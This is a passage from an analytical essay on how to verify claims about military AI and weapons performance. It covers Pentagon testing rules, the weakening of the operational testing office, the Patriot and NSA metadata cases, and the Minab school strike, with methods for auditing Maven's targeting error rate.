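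The manual on AI testing is one of those requirements and appears to still be in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and gives December 2024 as the latest date for the instruction that the manual implements. The board could presumably excuse a program from the manual's sealed test, but not from the law under which the testing office approves operational test plans for major weapons programs. The board may have little to waive for language models, since the manual excludes them. The 30-day target therefore applies most directly to the models that the Pentagon's rules on operational testing cover least.

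President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), puts more weight on testing. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", and directs agencies to make sure that no company can materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It gave the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review. On deployment, it only directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", although Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires them to deploy new models within a month. Their complaint that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work is better supported, because it assigns the writing of test methods but not the testing of each new model.

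There are serious reasons to move fast. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from ten years in a similar count in 2019. A language model would be out of date long before then. Delay can also endanger troops. If a new model misses ten launchers in every 100 and the old one misses 20, each month of testing leaves troops exposed to launchers they could have found. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for some uses, but the launcher example assumes that the new model is better at the task, and someone has to test it to find out.

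GAO also found that programs often blame testing for delays that began much earlier, with unrealistic plans that the tests then exposed. It recommends testing in short cycles from the start of development, with regular feedback from users. Hegseth's strategy similarly calls for giving operators AI and gathering their feedback within days. Such feedback can quickly reveal a confusing screen, but operators may never learn about the targets the software missed.

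Thirty days is long enough for a useful test if testers prepare the cases before the model comes out. A computer can run thousands of sealed cases quickly, but preparing them takes much longer. Trials with soldiers are harder to fit into that time. The Pentagon could reasonably let staff draft memos with a new model after the automated test alone, but wait to use it for targeting until a unit has tried it in realistic conditions.

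The Pentagon has sometimes moved more slowly than its target. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentioned plans to bring the chatbot Grok onto the department's networks on January 20. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's AI portal on August 31. Bringing in a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model from an existing one, and the delay doesn't show that anyone spent the time on testing.

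Anyone given a test score for a military AI system should therefore ask which version was tested, when, and what has changed since. The testing office's public reports used to include some of these details for major weapons, but the Pentagon has scrapped those reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

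## Checking that the testers were independent

The Pentagon's testing office, which wrote those public reports, exists because the armed services used to judge for themselves whether their new weapons were ready for combat. A service that has spent ten years arguing for a weapon is a poor judge of whether it works. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army air-defense gun called the Sergeant York had failed tests. The Senate backed the idea 91 to 5, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

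The Sergeant York was a tank chassis with two guns, a radar and a computer that was supposed to pick out enemy aircraft and decide which to shoot first. At a demonstration in 1982, the guns reportedly swung towards the reviewing stand and the guests ducked. The Army kept buying it, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in 1985, when more realistic tests showed that it added too little to the Army's existing weapons. By then the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

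### What the testing office can do

Under *10 U.S.C. § 139*, the president must choose the director for fitness, without regard to party, and with the Senate's consent. The president can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. According to PolicyRisk, the director reviews the services' operational tests and the budgets for them, and can speak to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval.

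Each service's own test command usually runs the tests, rather than the office. For a major weapons program, the office's director must approve the test plan before the test begins. The office's staff then watch the test, analyse the data and write a separate verdict. The law also keeps the contractor's employees out of the test, except in jobs they would do when the system is used in war. That exception could be large for AI, because some vendors station engineers with the units that use their software.

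The director's report must state whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. A system is "operationally effective" if ordinary users can accomplish their mission with it in realistic conditions. It is "operationally suitable" if they can keep it running, which depends on things like reliability, maintenance and training. A detector that found nearly every launcher but crashed every few hours might be effective and still unsuitable.

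Under *10 U.S.C. § 4171*, a major program can't go beyond low-rate production, a small early batch, until its initial operational test is complete and Congress has received the director's report. The report doesn't have to be favorable, so the defense secretary can order full production of a weapon that the director found ineffective, although Congress will know about the finding.

This rule suits tanks better than software. A tank factory takes years to move from a small batch to full production, which leaves time for a test. Once the Pentagon has approved an AI system for one unit, it can give the system to many other units within weeks. Maven's users doubled in about eight months. The rule also covers only major programs. The director can choose to treat a smaller program as major, but nobody is required to ask the director to do so.

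### Five questions about a tester

A checker can judge a tester's independence by asking who controls what the tester needs. The table compares the Army's test command with the Pentagon's testing office.

| Question | Army's test command | Pentagon's testing office |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its head? | Army leaders | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays? | Mostly the Army | Congress, but the defense secretary proposes the budget |
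| Who holds the raw data? | The Army | A nonprofit contractor |
| Who can change the report? | The command's own generals | The director; the secretary may add comments |
| Does a bad verdict delay anything? | Only if senior officials act on it | Full production waits for the report, whatever it concludes |

Both are more independent than a vendor or the program office that manages the contract. The Army's test command doesn't answer to the program office, and its generals sometimes report unfavorable results. But they work for the same leaders who decided to buy the system.

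Most good auditors show a draft to the people they are judging. GAO did so with its June 2026 review of the testing office, and included the Pentagon's technical comments "where appropriate". Such comments can improve a report, for example by correcting a wrong date. But it's a bad sign if the people under review can change the verdict, or if the earlier draft disappears.

Independence also has a drawback, because testers who stay away until the end find faults when they are expensive to fix. But testers who have worked beside the developers for two years may have started to share their hope that the system works. A sensible compromise is to let testers advise early and have someone else sign the final verdict.

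### The report the Army withdrew

In 2012 the Army was building the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) to combine intelligence from drones, intercepted calls, informants and other sources. Some units in Afghanistan preferred a rival product from Palantir. The Army's test command surveyed soldiers there who had used Palantir's software, and in April it issued a favorable report that recommended sending more of the company's servers to Afghanistan. A month later the command withdrew the report, told recipients to destroy it, and issued a new version without that recommendation.

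Representative Duncan Hunter, who had been pressing the Army to let units have Palantir, accused the Army of hiding evidence the troops needed. The Army's chief of staff ordered an inquiry.

The revision could have been justified. The survey mostly recorded opinions, and units that had asked for Palantir's software were likely to approve of it. Nobody had compared the two systems using the same intelligence and the same analysts, so a careful editor might well have cut a recommendation to buy more, but would have kept the first version and explained the change. Telling people to destroy that version made it harder to judge whether the command had fixed a weak argument or yielded to pressure.

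After an operational test that May and June, the same command found the latest version of DCGS-A, the Army's own system, not effective, not suitable and not survivable, partly because the servers kept failing. The Pentagon's testing office agreed. These findings are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that the Army's testers would say anything to protect the Army's program.

The bad verdict barely delayed the system. The Army removed the top-secret part, where many of the faults were, and in December 2012 the Pentagon approved the rest for full deployment. Palantir later sued the Army for refusing to consider commercial products properly, and won. In 2019 the Army chose Palantir to supply part of the system.

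Palantir was the outsider in 2012, but the Pentagon's leaders now back its Maven platform. A tester who found fault with Maven today would be going against leadership, as a tester who praised Palantir was then. A checker who receives a test report on Maven should ask for every earlier version, and ask who requested changes and why.

### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop any work the law didn't require and to reduce its staff. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

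The office has since recovered some posts. GAO counted 45 in January 2026, a little over a third of the original number. The cyber unit had nine posts, down from ten before the cuts, while the land warfare unit had five, down from 19. The office also lost a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That work presumably included AI.

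The number of programs that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had not been below 237 in the previous four years. Some programs left the list because the Pentagon had canceled them, merged them or finished testing them. Others left because the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, gives different totals (251 and 152), but they show a drop of about the same size (POGO, 2026).

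Each person has more to do than before the cuts, even though the list of programs is shorter. There were about two programs for each authorised post before the cuts, nearly six when staffing was lowest, and about four by January 2026. These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative. The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. An officer working in an unfamiliar field can miss a system's faults, even if the officer is fully independent.

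The office oversees few of the Pentagon's fast-track programs, which use the "middle tier of acquisition" to skip many of the usual steps and get new equipment to troops sooner. The Army used this route for the augmented-reality headset. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programs, so the cuts may not be the main reason for the low number. Action officers worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational tests.

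Two of GAO's other findings matter especially for secret systems. The office's raw test data are in a repository run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded nonprofit research center. When Hegseth ended the office's contractor support, work on the institute's contract stopped, and action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which even staff with the necessary clearances need in order to read and discuss classified material.

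The cuts also weakened the office's standing in arguments with the services. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials, roughly equivalent to a two-star general. Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated those positions and left lower-ranking action officers doing the deputies' work alongside their own. The director told GAO that he was trying to create more senior supervisory posts.

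### The case for the cuts, and what GAO could show

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. Most of that would have to come from contracts and other spending, because 96 posts at even $300,000 each would cost less than $29 million. In their letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked him for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate.

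He has also defended accepting more risk in buying weapons in general, saying in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But if a new system doesn't work, the troops who receive it bear that risk in battle.

There may have been another motive for the cuts. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported that they were triggered at least partly by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defense project. The sources were anonymous, so this remains an allegation. But the law protected the president's appointment of the director much better than it protected the director's staff, so a defense secretary who disliked the office's plans could easily weaken it. Congress has since tried to close this gap with its fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires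 the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. It also reported that action officers thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. As Military Times points out, this is a finding of risk, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught without the cuts. Some of the evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size.

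The lack of a known failure is only weak reassurance, though. GAO finished its work about a year after the cuts, and many weapons take longer than that to get from a test to the field. Fewer testers will also document fewer faults, even if there are just as many to find. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the report was overdue by May 2026, and the office was still analysing its workload in June.

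The public can also see less of the office's work now. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" for operational security. According to 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026), the worry was that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data. Software can piece together a weakness from details scattered over many pages, so this is a serious reason to be careful with new reports. The argument for hiding old reports is poor, because any foreign intelligence service could have copied them years ago.

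The law requires an unclassified version of each annual report that can be shared without restriction, and POGO argues that removing the reports appears to violate it. The group found the files still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August, with no links to them, and posted its own copies along with the oversight lists. Researchers can use those lists to check whether the office was overseeing a program in a given year. Terrill reported that Warren and Norcross had demanded that Hegseth restore the reports.

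### The defense bill for 2027

Congress may reverse some of this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version in July, 216 to 212, with Democrats objecting mainly to the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). POGO reports that a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on December 8, but the two chambers still disagreed about how to pass it (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

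Three sections of the final text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), concern testing.

Section 212 covers the office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". In June, section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dealt only with the deputies. It required enough of them to supervise the office's work and required all of them to come from the Senior Executive Service, which would undo one of Hegseth's changes. The negotiators added the annual reports to the section's title after the office took down its links, probably in response.

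Section 217 provides for regional test hubs and a "test and evaluation repository." In the House's June wording, the repository is a directory of places where the Pentagon and its partners can test equipment, which would help a small company find a test range. Despite its name, it would not address the two months without data, because it would not give the testing office its own copy of the test data. GAO had suggested that Congress consider giving the office that copy.

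Section 218 adjusts an alternative testing route that Congress created in the 2026 act. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes the route as one for "new warfighting capabilities". The Senate's earlier wording, on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, would replace a reference to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. This section may matter most for AI because the Pentagon often buys AI as software, but the Senate's amendment changes only which programs a clause refers to and sets no standard for a test.

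GAO had also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programs. The House's June wording of section 212 didn't include an explicit requirement, so a member of Congress who wanted an independent evaluation of a secret AI system might first have to persuade the director to put it on the list.

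## Measuring performance from records of real use

Even if an AI system was never independently tested, auditors may be able to measure its performance from wartime records. US forces have used Maven to work on thousands of targets in Iran. If the platform logged what it recommended, and someone later found out what was at each site, an auditor could calculate how often it was right in the conditions that matter most. But war records are messier than test records because nobody chose the cases in advance, people under fire forget to write things down, and those who hold the records often want a good result.

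### How to reconstruct a result

The auditor's work has four steps:

1. List every use. The list should include failures, cases where people overruled the system, and cases where it did nothing when it should have acted. A list of successes has no denominator.
2. Establish the ground truth from a source other than the system and its operators.
3. Ask what would have happened without the system. It deserves credit only for the difference it made.
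4. Grade the evidence for each case, then report how many cases fall into each grade. A single success rate hides the difference between a recovered warhead and a guess.

### The Patriot missile

In 1991 the Army's Patriot became the first missile-defense system to see combat. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, estimate that about 80 of Iraq's modified Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and that Patriot units fired at about 44 of them. Viewers around the world watched the explosions on television. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces, said Patriot's record was 33 for 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The official success rate then fell:

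| Date | Official success rate |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| April 1992 | 59% |

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) gives the last figure as 52 percent, probably because it counts only destroyed warheads. The Army also counted "mission kills", in which a Scud missed the defended area or did little damage there.

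The early claims were wrong partly because crews relied on the system's own reports of success. A Patriot explodes near its target, so there is a flash whether it hits or misses. The computer reported a "probable kill" when the missile detonated at the target's predicted position. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the blast was likely to destroy a warhead. The Iraqi missiles also tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets.

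Better records could have corrected these mistakes, but the Army had not routinely run data recorders on the Patriot units, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions. To save any radar data, an operator had to press a button during the attack. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Congressional Research Service analyst Hildreth (1992) found printouts of this data for only about a fifth of the warheads the Army said it had destroyed. Most of the other evidence came from people's reports. Hildreth warned against relying on memory, citing the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Officers' accounts of whether the plane had been climbing or descending contradicted the ship's radar tapes.

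GAO examined the two main documents behind the Army's claim of about 70 percent. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress, described the first as an inaccurate spreadsheet based on phone calls. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The officer who kept the spreadsheet said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

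The second document was a draft report on ground damage. One engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there, often after someone had filled in the craters. His draft assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage from it, although some units had never looked for any. A photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

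The Army redid its assessment, and GAO reviewed the cases in which the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence for about 9 percent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it. Combining GAO's findings with the Army totals in Sullivan and colleagues gives roughly this picture:

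| Evidence | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence that Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead | 4 |
| The Army was highly confident, but GAO found weaker evidence | 7 |
| The Army claimed a success with less confidence, or a mission kill | 15 |
| The Army did not claim a success | 18 |
| Total | 44 |

The 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though people sometimes quote it as Patriot's success rate. Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence. It may also have destroyed fewer than four, since the House committee doubted even the best cases. Hildreth testified that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead. An Israeli defense analyst told the committee that Israeli officers also credited Patriot with destroying one warhead, and perhaps with damaging two more.

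Major General Jay Garner told the committee that Patriot had given "a miracle performance", though the Army lacked scientific proof of its success. He said the Army had collected the best data it could in a war. That reasonably excuses missing data, but it doesn't justify counting cases without data as successes.

### What the television cameras could show

Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who later criticised the missile-defense decoy tests, looked for better evidence in news footage. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that he found 31 attempted interceptions and judged 24 to be clear misses. In the other seven, the fireball covered the Scud. Postol thought two or three of these were hits, but saw no sign that any had destroyed the warhead.

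The obvious objection is that news cameras record only 30 frames a second. A Scud about 11 kilometers up travelled some 70 meters between frames, but a Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 meters of it to destroy it. Peter Zimmerman, an analyst at CSIS, added that the Scud would always be past the explosion in the first frame that showed the blast, so a hit could look like a miss.

Zimmerman was right that the videos couldn't prove a hit, but they could still prove a miss if the gap was large enough. Suppose the Scud travels a distance J between frames. In the first frame that shows the explosion, the Scud is N times that distance past it. The explosion happened at most one frame earlier, so:

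true miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × J

Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, counted an attempt as a clear miss only if it missed by at least 140 meters. Most of the misses were much larger. Postol put the median at 600 meters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

The two men eventually scored 27 to 29 engagements (they couldn't rule out that two were duplicates) and judged 26 to 28 of them failures. The Army acknowledged only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. The two counts would conflict even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement.

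GAO sided with the critics of the videos in October 1992. Experts had told it that the pictures lacked depth and quality, and that television crews might have spliced different engagements together. But GAO did not do its own technical review of the tapes. Sullivan and colleagues, a group of scientists that the American Physical Society had first brought together, later reviewed the objections and found most of them weak. They didn't remeasure the tapes either, and one member, O'Dean Judd, had reservations about whether the bright object that Lewis and Postol tracked was really the warhead.

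Another reply, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argues that Lewis and Postol's criteria "virtually guarantee" a verdict of failure. If Patriot knocked a Scud off course and it exploded in an empty field, the Army could indeed call that a success while Lewis and Postol might call it a failure. But the Army claimed only four mission kills, too few to explain the gap of at least eight between the two sides' counts of failures.

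If GAO's four strong cases and the video scores are both right, Patriot stopped between 4 and 18 of the 44 Scuds, or 9 to 41 percent. That range is wide, but it excludes every official success rate in the first table.

### Scuds that would have failed anyway

It is also hard to know how much damage the Scuds would have done without Patriot. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, argued that common sense pointed to Patriot's success, because dozens of Scuds had come down in inhabited areas without catastrophic damage. But some Scuds that no Patriot had fired at also broke up and failed to explode properly. One of the four duds the Army recovered had landed in Israel before Patriot arrived. If a Patriot had been nearby, the Army might have counted that dud as a Patriot success.

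Postol instead compared the damage in Israel before and after Patriot's arrival. He found more damage afterwards, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result is hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate, but it can't show that Patriot increased the damage, because Iraq's aim or luck could have changed.

A list of Patriot launches would also leave out the system's worst failure. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a software error that grew the longer the system ran. A unit at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The unit never fired, so the Scud was not among the 44 engagements. An auditor of a targeting system would need to list the real targets that the system failed to find.

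Sullivan and colleagues recommended that the military send technical staff to war with new weapons solely to collect data. They also thought it was a mistake to let only the program office and the manufacturer judge the results, as the Army had done with Patriot. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs used in the same war were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

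### Fifty-four plots

Counting an intelligence program's successes is harder, because a success is often an attack that didn't happen. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The program was meant to find contacts among known and unknown terrorism suspects, according to an official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, defended the agency by saying its surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases around the world. Many people repeated this as a claim that it had disrupted 54 plots.

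Listing the cases individually shrinks the number. By Alexander's own count, 42 of the 54 were disrupted plots, while the rest involved support for terrorists, such as sending money. The total also covered two surveillance programs, one that collected phone records and one that collected the contents of foreigners' communications. The phone-records program had played a part in only 12 of the 54 cases.

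The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, examined those 12 cases. Its chairman described the board's work in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). For each case, the board asked what the phone records had contributed and whether investigators already had the information or could have got it another way. Its January 2014 report found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The report also found no case in which the program had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

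The board thought that in seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In other cases the records mainly gave investigators more contacts for suspects they already knew, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

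The board's majority also found the program unlawful. PCLOB recalled in a later report that it had concluded the law the NSA relied on did not authorise the program.

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand warned that if there was another attack, people would blame the intelligence agencies for failing to prevent it. Rappler reported that Cook disagreed with "the board's analysis of the efficacy of the program". She thought a tool could be valuable if it helped investigators decide which leads to pursue, confirmed other intelligence or gave them some peace of mind.

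The dissenters had a point, since seven years without a disrupted plot doesn't prove that a program would be useless against the next one. An FBI agent who can quickly rule out an American link may also have more time for a real threat. But the same argument could justify almost any surveillance program. Anyone who makes it should say how rarely the program would have to save investigators time, or how many years would have to pass without a success, for them to change their mind.

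Supporters also argued that the program could have caught Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, because he had phoned a number in Yemen that the NSA was already watching. The board replied that the government could have traced those calls without collecting everyone's records. A claim about what a program would have achieved needs to compare it with a realistic alternative, which in this case was a narrower search rather than no search at all.

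### Counting unique leads

In 2015 Congress replaced the bulk program with one in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. The board's 2020 report gave much clearer figures for the new program, which had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, 13 of which contained information the FBI already had. One of the other two led the FBI to look into a person and then drop the matter, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

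That comes to about $50 million for each unique lead. A "unique" lead is one that the FBI did not already have, so this measure largely accounts for what would have happened without the program. It doesn't capture everything, because a duplicate report might have helped to confirm a fact, and one unique lead could in principle be worth more than $100 million. But anyone defending the program's cost would at least know what they had to argue.

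The inspectors general who reviewed the earlier warrantless surveillance program in 2009 had worse records to work with, since the CIA had never routinely tracked how useful the program's reports were. The FBI had done a little better, sampling the tips it received between 2001 and 2004, according to a longer version of the Justice Department's part of that review, which the government released with redactions in 2015. The FBI counted a tip as a significant contribution if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or develop an informant, and 1.2 percent of the sampled tips qualified.

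A low share of useful tips doesn't by itself make a program worthless, because one good tip could matter more than 80 useless ones. But the FBI could report a rate because it drew its sample from all the tips. Nobody could calculate a rate from Alexander's 54 cases, since they came from a search for successes.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to the United States. Iranian officials say the attack killed more than 175 people.

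The best-established cause is outdated target data. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that found a wall had separated the two by 2016. American records still listed the building as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates.

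These details come mainly from anonymous officials, but several news organisations have reported the same basic error. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early military finding of a "targeting error". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military investigation found US forces likely responsible. President Trump disputes this and said in June, "I don't think it was us."

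There is less evidence about Maven's part. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later published a different account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Maven reportedly recommended the school as one of that day's targets, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

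The two accounts can both be true. People may have failed to update the database, Maven may have passed on the error, and the staff may have trusted Maven more than they would have trusted an old database entry. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment. Even if he is right, Maven may have played a large role by influencing that decision.

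The Pentagon had not published its findings by October 23, so the reports about Maven remain unconfirmed. The Pentagon may also lack some of the evidence. After a notable strike, military analysts usually review all the available imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering this review. One source said the review couldn't run at the same time as the separate investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program.

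### The logs that would settle Maven's part

It is still unclear whether Maven brought the school to planners' attention or merely repeated a target they had already chosen. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. An investigator with access to the right records could answer most of these questions:

| Question | Record |
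|---|---|
| Had planners listed the site before Maven recommended it? | Dated copies of the target lists from before the war |
| Why did Maven recommend it? | The data Maven had on the site, the software version, and the site's rank and confidence score |
| What did the users see? | A record of the screen, including the date of the imagery and any warnings |
| How carefully did they check? | The time they spent on this target, and how many other recommendations they rejected that day |
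| Did anyone vet the intelligence? | The vetting request and the reply, or proof that there was neither |

If the lists show that planners chose the school in 2025 and Maven copied the entry, then Maven failed to catch a mistake but didn't introduce it. If the school first appeared in Maven's recommendations on February 28 and a user approved it within a minute, Maven's part in the mistake would be much larger.

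The investigator should also rerun the same software on the same data with the building's label corrected. If Maven no longer recommends the site, the old label was decisive. To find out what people would have done without Maven, the investigator could ask experienced planners who don't know the case to work through the old database and the imagery by hand, with the school hidden among other sites. If most of them also choose the school, Maven probably made little difference. The test would be imperfect, because planners who haven't heard of Minab would be hard to find and wouldn't be under the pressure of war.

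### Why one failure gives no error rate

The Minab strike doesn't show how often Maven is wrong. One mistake among the campaign's 13,000 targets is an error rate of less than 0.01 percent, but only if all the others were correct. The world learned about Minab because more than 100 children died there. A missile strike on an empty warehouse listed in an old record as a barracks might never be reported in the news.

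Critics can't infer a high error rate from Minab either, because American forces made terrible mistakes long before Maven existed. In 1991 they bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians.

An auditor could estimate the rate by picking 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and having independent analysts find out what was at each one. If six were wrong, the estimate would be 2 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.7 and 4.3 percent, or very roughly 100 to 560 wrong targets in the whole campaign. Even if the analysts found no errors in the sample, as many as 130 of the 13,000 could still be wrong.

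That would be the error rate of the whole campaign. To isolate Maven's effect, the auditor would have to compare targets that Maven recommended with similar ones that staff found without it. If the true error rates were 2 percent and 1 percent, the auditor would need about 2,300 targets from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This would be a lot of work, but much of the evidence should already exist, because the military routinely assesses the damage from its strikes.

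Auditors could also use the Minab case to look for the same fault in other targets. They could search the tool that held the 2019 note for warnings about other sites on the target list, and check every target whose imagery was several years old. This would probably find errors faster than a random sample would. But the share of errors among those targets wouldn't be Maven's overall error rate, because the auditors would have picked the targets most likely to be wrong.

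## Checking a claim from outside, without clearance

People without a clearance have to work with whatever information becomes public. A reporter, for example, can't pick 300 targets at random from a secret list and find out what was at each one. How the information became public affects how far they can trust it.

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and budget records | Who sold what, when and for how much | They say little about performance, and secret contracts are missing |
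| Information requests | The exact wording of an official document | They are slow, and the agency decides what to black out |
| Public demonstrations | That a system can do a task once | The seller picks the task and the conditions |
| Insiders' testimony | How people really use a system | Each insider sees only part of it and may have a grievance |
| Leaked test reports | Faults and figures that officials kept private | The report may be a draft, or out of date |
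| Satellite images | What stood at a site and what a strike destroyed | They can't show who was inside or why someone chose the site |
| Witnesses on the ground | Who died, and how they lived | Neighbors may not know, or dare to say, who belonged to an armed group |

These sources work best on physical facts. Theodore Postol could show from television footage that Patriot missiles had missed, and satellite images show that the school in Minab stood beside a military base. These sources are much weaker evidence of what happened inside a computer. A month after the Minab strike, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether AI had played any part. The later reports of Maven's role came from insiders.

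Demonstrations need particular caution. Palantir's public demonstrations of Maven show which steps the software combines, but not how often it fails. Knowing the steps helps an outsider work out what a test should cover. A reporter who attends a demonstration could ask to choose the next image.

### What contract records show

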